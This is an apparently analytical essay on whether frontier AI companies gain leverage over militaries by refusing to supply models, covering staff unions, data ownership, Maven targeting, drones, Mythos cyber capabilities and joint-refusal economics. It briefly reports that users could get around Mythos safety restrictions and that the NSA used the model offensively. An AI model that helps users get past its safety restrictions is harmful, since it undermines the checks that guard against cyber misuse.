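DeepMind's London staff are trying to fix the weakness that Belfield identified. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on November 12 two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a union recognition ballot covering about 1,000 people. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number at 1,200 and reports that the organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. DeepMind argues that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours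 and holiday pay. It is probably right about the law, because compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more.

Staff have had more success over free speech. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori published a contract clause banning employees from disparaging DeepMind for life, and that the company has since backed down over gagging former staff. Google gave up much less by making that concession than it would by losing the Pentagon as a customer.

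### Most AI workers do not object to all defence work

The people who sign letters are self-selected, and surveys suggest that most of their colleagues are less opposed to military work. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and received 160 responses. Asked how they felt about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and under a quarter were negative, including 7% who were extremely negative.

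The answers depended heavily on the project. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent one of five imaginary contracts and asked whether they would work on it. 86% were willing to help predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42% for augmented-reality headsets meant to make American soldiers more effective in battle. Each group had only about 20 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant. When asked what they would do if their employer bid for the contract, very few respondents said they would resign or protest in public. Those who objected more often said they would avoid working on the project.

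RAND, a policy research institute, ran a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. It included employees of large Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, according to CSET. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* reported that at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. These objections are close to one of the two limits Anthropic set in 2026, which suggests that staff would support a conditional refusal more than a full one.

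Both surveys have serious weaknesses. Only 4% of the people CSET contacted replied, and about 1% of those RAND contacted, so those who replied may differ from those who did not. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT and covered software and AI workers in general, while the people who now train frontier models are a small and unusual group. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers with papers at leading conferences, who are closer to that group, and found that they had little trust in national militaries.

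However, a military needs only a minority of researchers to be willing to do defence work. If 38% of the people Zeki tracks were positive about it, that would be about 7,900 people. If the true share were a tenth of that, it would still be about 800, four times as many as DeepSeek listed on its report.

Some AI researchers want to do military work. Respondents to the CSET survey most often named interesting problems as a benefit of Pentagon work, and some mentioned data and equipment they could not get elsewhere. In 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research. Defence start-ups such as Anduril in the United States and Helsing in Germany recruit engineers specifically for military work. Most of these start-ups don't train frontier models, though, so their engineers can't directly replace the people who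 do.

AI may also make individual researchers less important, since it now writes most of the leading companies' code. The DeepMind organisers told Steinhorn that they wanted a union before companies could claim that automation had made them replaceable. So far the companies have kept hiring, and since 2022 research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, although averages over four years could hide a recent slowdown. If automation goes further, a small government team could do the work of a much larger one, using coding tools from any company willing to sell them.

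### Companies hold the general data, states the combat data

Skilled staff can resign, but data stays with its owner, who can copy it at almost no cost. Who holds it depends on what kind of data it is.

| Kind of data | Main holder | How the other side could get it |
|---|---|---|
| General text, images and code | Frontier companies | A military could collect or license most of it |
| Records of user interactions | Frontier companies | A military could record its own, much smaller, group of users |
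| Training tasks made by experts | Frontier companies | A military could hire the same contractors and use its own experts |
| Drone video, signals and combat records | States | A company would need a government's permission |

Frontier companies start with a huge amount of general text, much of it from the public web. Anyone can download a large archive of web pages for free. Books are more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. The US government could use copyrighted books more easily, because copyright owners can sue it for compensation but can't get a court to make it stop. Here too, the companies' main advantage is their researchers, who know which text to keep and in what proportions.

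Records of user interactions show a company where its model fails. If a programmer rewrites the model's suggestion, the company can learn from the correction, provided its privacy rules allow that. ChatGPT has hundreds of times as many users as GenAI.mil, so OpenAI sees far more of these corrections. In classified work, however, Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so the Pentagon had the only records of how analysts used Claude, and it could use them to test a substitute.

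Companies also pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write difficult tasks and ways to check the answers. The model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Contractors such as Scale AI, which also works for the Pentagon, supply this material. The Pentagon has better experts on military subjects, since few people outside government can judge an intelligence assessment based on secret sources.

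Almost all combat data belongs to states. It includes drone video, radar and radio signals, and records of which attacks hit their targets. Someone has to label what each piece of video shows before a model can learn to recognise a tank, and much of the data is too secret to give to ordinary annotators.

Ukraine has gone furthest in putting such data to use. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022 and was adding five or six terabytes a day. Developers can use such footage to train drones to recognise targets, or to study which weapons work best in which conditions. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system that would let allies train their own AI models on the country's combat data,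 which he has described as one source of Ukraine's bargaining power with other governments. Ukraine also opened a secure data room, built with Palantir, where developers can train models to detect and intercept enemy drones.

Ukraine's position is a little like a frontier company's. Its footage would be very hard for others to reproduce, and Ukraine can decide who uses it and on what terms. It also has the same reason to keep producing more, since old footage loses value as both armies change their drones and tactics.

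Combat footage mainly improves small, specialised models. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that language models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on something like a drone. Even the world's best drone video would not enable a state to build a replacement for Claude. A company doesn't need combat data to sell the military a model for reading reports, and the military doesn't have to share its records with the company, because it can process them with a model installed on its own network.

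### Researchers give companies more leverage than data does

A government could buy or collect most of the general data it lacked within months, if it had people who knew what to look for. Building a team takes longer. xAI announced itself in July 2023 with founders from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories, and in February 2025 it released Grok 3, its first model to compete with the best. That took 19 months, even though xAI had Elon Musk's money and could pay whatever it liked. A government would probably need longer, but it could recruit while it built its data centre, which would take about two years. The shortage of people would then add little to the delay, unless the government could not attract researchers at all.

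A company benefits from this scarcity only as long as its researchers stay. Refusing the Pentagon doesn't seem to have driven Anthropic's researchers away, and Anthropic was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind in a year that included the dispute. Some of them may have moved because of the dispute, although the prospect of valuable shares was probably a stronger attraction. If researchers who object to military work do gather at the company that refuses it, that company will find it easier to keep refusing. Its competitors will have fewer objectors and so will be less likely to refuse.

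## Which military uses need a frontier model

Scarce chips and researchers give a company leverage only over military work that needs a frontier model. One way to test whether a task needs one is to compare how well it could be done with the newest model and with a model a year older. A military whose supplier stops supplying it faces roughly that gap, because it keeps its installed copy, which falls further behind the newest models every month until the military gets a substitute.

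The loss depends partly on how much of the job the model does. A replacement that takes twice as long adds 10% to a ten-hour job if the model's share is one hour, and 90% if its share is nine. The loss also depends on whether the user is racing an opponent. If a hacker finds a flaw a month late, the software's owner may have already fixed it, but a memo that takes an extra hour is usually still useful.

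Militaries seldom publish comparisons of old and new models on military tasks, so the last column of this table is an estimate based on how each system works.

| Use | What the frontier model does | What the rest of the system does | Cost of a model a year older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | Reads code, looks for weaknesses and tests them | Supplies the code and a safe place to run tests | High |
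| Intelligence and targeting in Maven | Searches and summarises reports, answers questions | Combines data, detects objects, matches weapons to targets | Moderate |
| Office work on GenAI.mil | Drafts and summarises documents | Holds the files, email and records | Low for single documents, higher for agents |
| Drone guidance | Nothing in flight | A small vision model follows the target and steers | Close to zero |

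### How the Maven Smart System works

Palantir's Maven Smart System turns military data into a list of possible targets, which people approve or reject. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including satellites, drones and intercepted communications. The software first puts these data into a common format, so a radar signal and a photograph of the same truck end up in the same record.

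Computer-vision models then search the images. Developers trained them on at least four million hand-labelled pictures of military objects, such as warships. The user's screen shows possible targets in yellow boxes, and friendly forces and no-strike zones in blue ones. An officer approves or rejects each target and ranks the approved ones by priority. Another part of the software recommends aircraft and munitions based on factors such as flying time and what each aircraft is carrying. Maven can then pass the officer's decision directly to a weapons system.

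Language models are a recent addition to military AI. Project Maven began analysing drone video in 2017, and by February 2024 it was helping to choose targets for American air strikes in the Middle East. Nine months later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would bring Claude to defence agencies. Palantir's newer tools use a frontier model to let an analyst ask questions about a stack of uploaded reports, build an assistant for a particular job, or check which information may go to an ally.

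By published estimates, computer vision raised the number of targets Maven could handle from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000, and language models raised it to 5,000. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, ten times what had been possible before the system existed. If these figures are right, computer vision alone could have come close to supporting the first day's strikes, and aircraft and bombs probably limited the strikes more than language models did. The comparison is rough, though, because handling a target on a screen is not the same as striking it, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war.

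*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also points out that several armed forces routinely used AI in targeting well before Claude. The scale and pace of the operations in Iran did seem new.

With a year-old model, an analyst would probably spend more time correcting summaries and would have to break a long enquiry into smaller questions. The image detection, the shared database and the weapon recommendations would work as before. Maven's users had stopped using Claude by the summer.

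However, Maven's dependence on language models may be growing. In September 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran the programme, said that by June 2026 it would begin sending commanders intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated". If people stop writing or checking these reports, the model's mistakes will reach commanders uncorrected, and using a weaker model will do much more harm.

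### What is known about Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Many accounts of Claude in combat confuse what Maven did with what Claude did. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, effectively confirmed that Claude had been part of Maven when he told reporters in September that the department had moved Maven to other models.

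The more specific claims come from unnamed sources. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) reports that two of them confirmed the military was using Claude against Iran, but by March 5 the Pentagon had not explained how. The Washington Post gave the fullest account and called Claude a tool that the Pentagon might find difficult to give up (reprinted in The News as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran*, 2026).

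According to The Decoder's summary of the two accounts, the Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, given their exact coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that Palantir's software recommended weapons, taking account of stockpiles and past results, and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike would be legal. Both accounts describe Maven as a whole, and it could find and rank targets without a language model. Assessing the legal grounds for a strike sounds more like a language model's work, but the reports do not establish that Claude did it.

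Defense One (2026) made a similar objection after an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab. A Pentagon logistics programmer had told a local news outlet that the department was building a "Claude-based system" into many of its core operational decisions. Defense One replied that this did not quite describe Claude's role at Central Command, where the model was one part of the larger Maven system.

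The evidence on Venezuela is thinner. US special forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the operation had used Claude through Palantir. Reuters repeated the report in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026) but could not immediately verify it. Sources told Axios that Claude was used during the raid as well as in the preparations, but Axios could not confirm what Claude had done. The military had previously used Claude to analyse satellite images and intelligence, so it may have used Claude the same way here.

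Anthropic told Fox News that it could not comment on whether any particular operation had used Claude, and it may not know. The company cannot read the military's prompts on classified systems, and Scientific American reports that one of its executives asked Palantir whether the raid had involved Claude. The question alarmed the Pentagon, although Anthropic denies meaning it as criticism of any operation.

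If the reports are right, US forces trusted Claude enough to use it when lives were at stake. That is evidence that Claude was useful, but much weaker evidence that the military needed the best model available, because nobody outside the military can tell what a weaker model would have got wrong.

### Drones fly on small models

Guiding an attack drone is a very different task from analysing reports. In a common design, a soldier steers the drone by radio while watching video from its camera, and selects a target on the screen. Enemy jamming often cuts the radio link during the last few hundred metres. A small vision model on the drone then finds the target again in each new video frame, and the autopilot steers towards it.

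A drone whose camera takes 30 frames a second has about 33 milliseconds to process each one. At 25 metres per second, it travels less than a metre in that time. If it had to wait two seconds for an answer from a large language model, it would travel 50 metres. Jamming its radio link would also cut it off from any model running in a distant data centre.

A small attack drone cannot realistically carry a frontier model on board. At one byte per weight, a vision model with 10 million weights fits into about 10 megabytes of memory. A language model with a trillion weights, a plausible size for a frontier model, would need a terabyte. That would fill the memory of 13 H100 chips, which together can draw about 9 kilowatts and are far more hardware than the drone could carry or power.

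Replacing this year's frontier model with last year's would therefore not affect a drone in flight. An out-of-date vision model is a bigger problem, because armies change their vehicles and camouflage, but states can retrain it on the recent combat footage they have. Frontier models help engineers write a drone's software and label its training video, so losing access to them would slow development a little, though the engineers could probably use an ordinary commercial coding tool instead.

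Frontier models could matter more on the ground, where a headquarters might use one to plan a mission for hundreds of drones or to turn a commander's spoken order into instructions for each drone. That work resembles what language models do in Maven, and an older model would do it less reliably.

So the second premise fails for the weapons many people picture when they think of military AI. Fully autonomous lethal weapons were one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. A drone can recognise and attack vehicles by itself using a small vision model, so withholding Claude does not stop anyone from building one.

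### Finding software flaws

Of all military uses, cyber operations come closest to needing a frontier model. When a security team uses a language model to find flaws in software, the model carries out most of the steps: it reads the code, predicts where an unexpected input might break the program, writes a test, checks the result and tries again. An attacker also needs an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to get into the system, and the model can help write that too.

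A weaker model does much worse on long jobs like this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 98% it would do so only 13% of the time, although a user asking it single questions would hardly notice the difference. Real models can catch and repair some of their mistakes, so the formula exaggerates the gap, but small improvements in accuracy still compound over many steps.

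Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, is the best evidence that a newer model can make a large difference. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited it to about 40 organisations because it considered the model's offensive abilities too dangerous to release more widely. Most users whose purpose was known were looking for holes in their own systems. One source told Axios that they included the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's secret networks. The Next Web's *The US blacklisted Anthropic as a security threat* reports that about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, found more than 10,000 critical flaws in one month.

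Anthropic benefits commercially from a reputation for building powerful models, so evidence from the government is useful here. A US official said that its Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours during a joint test with intelligence agencies (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had gone further at a hearing on June 11, saying that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, a claim he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. But the official told Finley that finding a flaw within hours did not mean the model could exploit it in that time, and The Economist's defence editor cited a US official who said Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

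More than 100 security experts and executives told the government in a June letter that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding flaws and weaponising exploits but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. They were asking the government to lift its restrictions on Mythos, which gave them a reason to play down its powers. They also argued that it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools, but the loss would hardly matter if other tools were just as good.

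Their letter compared Mythos with other current models, not with year-old ones. Cyber operations may therefore need a frontier model, but not one from any particular company. A joint refusal by every frontier company would hurt those operations much more than a refusal by Anthropic alone.

The NSA reportedly uses Mythos for attack as well as defence. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* relays a Financial Times story that half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, adapting the model to specialised tasks. The newspaper's sources did not know whether the engineers helped with live operations. If the story is right and Anthropic withdrew, the NSA would lose the engineers' help as well as the model, and any substitute would need to be adapted to the same tasks.

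### How parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5

In June 2026, parts of the NSA suddenly lost access to a leading model because of a government order. Anthropic had not refused to supply the agency, and had kept working with it after the Pentagon blacklisted the company in March.

Anthropic had followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5, and in early June it released Fable 5, a more limited version, to the public. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models after Amazon warned that users could get around their safety restrictions. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic complied by turning them off for all its customers, including Americans, though it thought the security concern did not justify the order.

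Some NSA analysts then learned on a Friday, probably June 19, that they would lose Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. A second source told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements. The Economist's defence editor, citing the same official who had corrected Warner, wrote that the NSA's red teams had also lost Mythos. A red team tests an organisation's security by trying, with permission, to break into its systems.

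Anthropic cannot switch off a copy of its model on the Pentagon's own systems, so perhaps the analysts were reaching Mythos 5 through outside servers while the agency had its own copy of an earlier version. The loss of access may also have been legal instead of technical. The official said that the red teams' authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing, so they might have had to stop even if their copy still worked.

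The government soon began to reverse the order. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Semafor did not name the NSA among them. Other organisations still needed a licence, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide by July 1.

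If the NSA was on Lutnick's list, its analysts were without Mythos 5 for perhaps a week or two. Defense One expected the loss to disrupt at least some of the agency's work, but public accounts mention no failed operations. This was a mild test, because the earlier version that the NSA might have fallen back on was only about two months old. It was still harsher than a refusal would normally be, because a company that refuses usually leaves the military with the copy it has already installed.

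The speed of the reversal suggests that Washington found losing Mythos harmful, although the NSA was only one of many users affected. Companies and allied governments had also lost access to it for their own cyber defences and were pressing for its return.

### Office work and the bottlenecks around the model

Most military users of AI do ordinary office work with it. On GenAI.mil, people draft memos, summarise long documents and look things up. A year-old frontier model can do most of this well enough. It may write a clumsier first draft or miss a detail in a long file, but the user will normally read the draft before sending it on.

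A US official told Vincent in September that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, a twelvefold difference. A better model alone probably wouldn't close much of that gap. The official blamed the lack of agents and of programming access (an API), which would let other software send work to the model automatically. GenAI.mil also could not work inside the official's email inbox. Without these connections, users have to paste text into the portal and copy the answer out by hand. The figure is one person's estimate, though, and the work done at home presumably did not involve the same files or security checks.

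Staff also need training. Another official told Vincent that people on their team could not enter the office with work they had not first run through AI. This was partly to force them to learn, because using AI well is "a different skill". In July, a GenAI.mil task force was teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. The other official could not build any in September, so access to the tools seems to vary between users. A better model is of little help to people who do not know what to ask it or cannot use its most useful features.

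Data access is a separate problem in the military, where a report may be on a network the model cannot reach or be restricted to certain readers. Maven's main technical achievement was arguably putting many sources into one format, which took years and did not depend on any frontier company. A military that replaced its language model could keep all of that work.

Procurement can hold up a model even after everyone agrees it is useful. The Pentagon traditionally buys equipment in stages, from research to production to maintenance, which suits an aircraft better than software that changes every month. Project Maven got around this by keeping its software in the research stage permanently, so that contractors could keep updating it. Politics can also cause delays. In June, agencies wanted Mythos, but the White House had given them no clear guidance on using it after its attempt to ban Anthropic's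 products ran into trouble (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*).

A refusal usually hurts users less when something other than the model is holding them back, but a shortage of chips made the NSA more dependent on Anthropic's model, Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, which relays a New York Times report, the newest models from OpenAI and its competitors needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and the intelligence agencies had too few of them. Even a better model from a competitor would not have helped if the NSA could not run it. Mythos also ran on older chips, which reportedly made it the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, personally approved its continued supply despite the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

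Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, but those chips have to be inside a secure network. The newest chips also need liquid cooling and more electricity than standard government computer rooms can provide. The Next Web reports that the White House approved a request to Congress for $9 billion to build suitable data centres, and moved $800 million from other budgets to start buying computing capacity immediately.

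If the money solves the problem, the agencies will be able to run agents on far more of their work, and model quality will matter more to them. They will also be able to install several companies' models side by side. They would then depend more on frontier models in general but less on Anthropic.

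## When a refusal is costly: substitutes, delay and the number of companies refusing

A military that can run several companies' models side by side loses little if one company refuses to supply it. Much of the case for corporate leverage therefore depends on the third premise, that no good substitute is quickly available. Economists and political scientists have studied a similar problem in trade between states, where one country may threaten to cut another off.

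### Power from a trade that is hard to replace

The classic account of trade dependence is Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). One of its main cases is Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. By 1938 Germany was buying more than half of Bulgaria's exports, but Bulgaria supplied under 2% of Germany's imports. Germany could have bought tobacco elsewhere, while Bulgaria had no other customer of that size. The Bulgarian government therefore had good reason not to offend Berlin, even if Berlin never threatened it. Hirschman measured this kind of dependence with an early version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration.

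A seller has this sort of power only if the buyer gains a lot from the trade, would need a long time or a lot of money to replace it, and would lose more from a break than the seller would. The size of each side matters less. According to the Harvard Gazette (2025), two economists who tested Hirschman's predictions on modern trade data found that the United States had less power over its trading partners than its size would suggest.

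Anthropic met these conditions quite well in early 2026. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Claude had until recently been the only language model approved for classified work, and that rebuilding the government's internal systems around another model would be "a headache". Losing the contract would cost Anthropic at most $100 million a year, under 1% of the $18 billion in revenue it then projected for 2026.

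But Hirschman was writing about sovereign states. Bulgaria could not pass laws for Germany, whereas Anthropic has to obey the laws of the government it refused. Understanding AI argued that the Pentagon's real leverage was the supply-chain-risk designation, which might force other companies to choose between Anthropic and the federal government.

### Is a frontier model a chokepoint?

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, describe the power that comes from controlling the centre of a network. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it. If a bank loses access, joining a rival service is useless until other banks join too. A state with authority over SWIFT can therefore do great harm by shutting someone out, which Farrell and Newman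 call the chokepoint effect.

This power requires a network with only one or a few hubs that users cannot easily bypass. It also requires legal or physical control of those hubs, and domestic institutions able to use that control. The United States and its allies met all these conditions with SWIFT. For the internet, Washington could make companies hand over information, but it had no institutions for cutting other states off. Farrell and Newman doubt that their theory applies to ordinary markets with many suppliers and no shared network. They also distinguish this power from dependence on a single supplier, which is closer to what Hirschman described.

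Frontier models mostly don't meet the first requirement. If the Pentagon switches from Claude to ChatGPT, ChatGPT works just as well whether or not anyone else switches. Something like a network does form inside a military as staff build agents and connect databases around one system, but most of that work is in the integrator's software, so Palantir's Maven is more like a hub than Claude is.

Control is also a problem for the company. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines this power as something any "actor" can have, so a company could qualify. But the US government has jurisdiction over Anthropic, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used it to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. There, a state used a company's product as a chokepoint against outsiders, which is close to what Farrell and Newman describe. A company that withholds its product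 from its own government has no comparable authority over that government, so Hirschman's account fits its position better.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose three companies train frontier models. Company A has the best one. B's best model is as good as A's was two months ago, and C's is four months behind A's. The best usable open-weight model, which nobody can withhold, is eight months behind A's. The military uses A's models and receives each new version immediately. Approving and installing a model from a new source takes six months, and A's models keep improving during that time. After that, the military also receives the new source's updates immediately.

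lasting lag = smallest lag among the sources still available

lag on the substitute's first day = lasting lag + switching time

| Companies refusing | Best source left | Lasting lag | Lag on the substitute's first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 0 months | No switch needed |
| A | B | 2 months | 8 months |
| A and B | C | 4 months | 10 months |
| A, B and C | Open-weight model | 8 months | 14 months |

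Each row includes the six months of switching time only once, because the military makes a single switch when companies refuse together. The added lag is also temporary. B's model is eight months behind when it enters service, because the military chose that version six months earlier, but B's next update cuts the lag to two months. On the day B's model enters service, the military would do better with its old copy of A's model, which is only six months behind.

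The lasting lag depends on the best supplier still willing to sell. If B and C refuse but A keeps selling, there is no lasting lag. If only A refuses, the lag is two months. B's refusal then adds two months, and C's adds another four, for a total of eight. C, the company with the weakest model, can therefore make the largest difference, but only if the other two have already refused. Six of the eight months depend on more than one company refusing.

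However many companies refuse, the military's lasting lag cannot exceed that of the best open-weight model. If that model were three months behind A instead of eight, a refusal by all three companies would leave the military three months behind. C's decision would no longer matter, because the military would prefer the open-weight model to C's.

The military could spend longer switching if the companies refused one at a time. If B refused only after the military had finished installing B's model, and C then did the same, the military would spend 18 months switching instead of six. A sensible buyer would approve B and C in advance, which would cut the switching time to almost nothing. The Pentagon has moved toward this with its list of eight suppliers for classified networks.

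### When the delay gets longer or matters more

The example assumes that the gaps between companies stay the same. Suppose B instead makes only nine months' worth of A's progress each year. Its lag would grow from two months to five in the first year, and A's refusal would have a larger effect the longer it lasted. This could happen if the best models help their makers develop the next ones. But followers can catch up by imitating the leader's products, and then the effect would shrink even if A kept refusing. Even a constant lag of two months would matter more if progress sped up, because more would change in those two months.

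Lag in months is also a poor measure when one company's model can do something that no other model can. B's model may be only two months behind on average and still be useless for a particular job, and the military would then have to wait until somebody reproduced the missing ability. That ability can be as ordinary as running on older chips, which reportedly made Mythos the NSA's only quick option for its classified networks. A slightly weaker rival that also ran on those chips would have been a better substitute than a stronger model that didn't.

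Switching takes longer when a model is deeply integrated. If an agency has built A's model into 40 tools, and each takes a team two weeks to adapt and retest, five teams would need 16 weeks, plus time for any security approval. A portal where staff type questions has far fewer connections to change. The Pentagon's move away from Claude took months, although much of Maven does not depend on a language model. A buyer can shorten this delay by having its integrator build tools that work with several models, which makes the next refusal less effective.

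Each day of delay does a military more harm during a war, but a war will not start during most delays. If the chance of a war starting in any given month were 1%, one would start during about 8% of eight-month gaps. A military at war would also hurry. It could skip tests it would normally require, and keep using its old copy even if the contract forbade it.

Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's final demand on the night of February 26, 2026, and the war with Iran began on February 28. The refusal caused little immediate delay because US forces reportedly kept using their installed copy of the model, even though this was a very bad time for the military to lose its main language model. A company that ran the model on its own servers could do more harm by refusing, and would give the government much more reason to stop it.

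### "Someone else will sell it"

The usual objection to a refusal is that another company will take the contract. In the example, if B's model were as good as A's and the military had already approved it, A's refusal would change only which company got paid. The situation in February 2026 was similar. Fortune (2026) reported that while Anthropic was refusing, OpenAI and xAI had accepted contracts allowing all lawful purposes, and xAI had agreed to put its models on some classified systems. The new supplier may also have fewer scruples, in which case the refusal removes the only company asking for limits.

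One reply is that the substitute will be worse, because otherwise the military would have chosen it in the first place. This is true in the example, but less convincing for 2026. The Pentagon relied on Claude partly because Claude was approved first, and if Maven's users prefer the newer ChatGPT, as the Pentagon says, the substitute is already better than the old copy of Claude. The Pentagon may also have to pay more, since a buyer with fewer suppliers has less bargaining power, but this would matter little because even a much higher price would be a tiny part of its budget.

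Another reply is that a replacement can arrive too late to prevent harm. Wildeford argues in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic* that Google's departure from Project Maven did lasting damage even though the project survived. Analysts with far more drone footage than they could watch did not get the tools they had expected, and programmes that had taken months to plan and staff had to start again. Wildeford does not say how long the delay was, so the example supports the view that refusals can cause disruption but does not show how much. A company also cannot rely on such disruption for long, because a buyer that has suffered it once will arrange a second supplier.

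A refusal could also lead other companies to refuse, and at first this seemed possible. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, and that their companies may have feared revolts by their engineers. A coalition of unions and other worker groups urged Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft to refuse the Pentagon's demands if they "or the frontier labs they invest in" signed further contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026). If the cloud companies had agreed, the refusal could have spread to the suppliers of computing power.

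None of Anthropic's main competitors refused, although its example may have influenced OpenAI's decision to renegotiate parts of its deal. By May, eight companies had agreed to go onto classified networks, even though Wildeford had predicted that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic would persuade companies never to do so. These companies apparently concluded instead that refusing was dangerous.

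A company may benefit from refusing. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Pentagon standoff signals a broader corporate pushback* (2026), Anthropic's valuation depends on its reputation as the safe alternative, and the dispute brought it good publicity, especially among technical staff. But this benefit probably shrinks as more companies refuse, because refusing then does less to set each one apart.

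The replies above leave out what happens when every company accepts the objection. A, B and C can each say truthfully that somebody else would sell, and conclude that its own refusal would achieve little. If all three sell for this reason, the military gets everything, although by refusing together they could have set it back eight months. Whether the objection is right therefore depends on whether the companies can act together.

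### The reward for breaking ranks

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the military spends $600 million a year on frontier models and divides it equally among the companies willing to sell. With three suppliers, each gets $200 million. If A refuses, B and C get $300 million each. If B also refuses, C gets all $600 million. C's refusal would then add four months to the lag, more than either of the others did. But C would also have the strongest financial reason to sell, because refusing would cost it three times as much as it would have at the start.

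For companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, the government's goodwill matters more than these sums. A company that keeps that goodwill may find it easier to get permits and export licences, while the government may blacklist one that refuses alone. The government can give companies more reason to abandon a joint refusal by punishing the first company to refuse and welcoming the next one to sign.

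A joint refusal would also be hard to monitor. Companies can see each other's public statements but not necessarily their contracts, and the Pentagon's 2025 agreements became public only after a lawsuit. If a company kept a contract secret for some time, or supplied its model through an integrator, the other companies would be giving up business without knowing that the refusal had already failed. Employees could leak some of these deals, but leaks are a weaker check when the project is classified.

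### Why a joint refusal could be illegal

Companies usually deal with temptations like these by signing a contract with each other, but a contract to refuse to supply military AI might break the law. It could count as a group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, which American courts have long treated with suspicion.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits any "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that courts usually judge an agreement in one of two ways. Some kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning illegal regardless of any benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They may take either approach to a group boycott, depending on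 who takes part and why.

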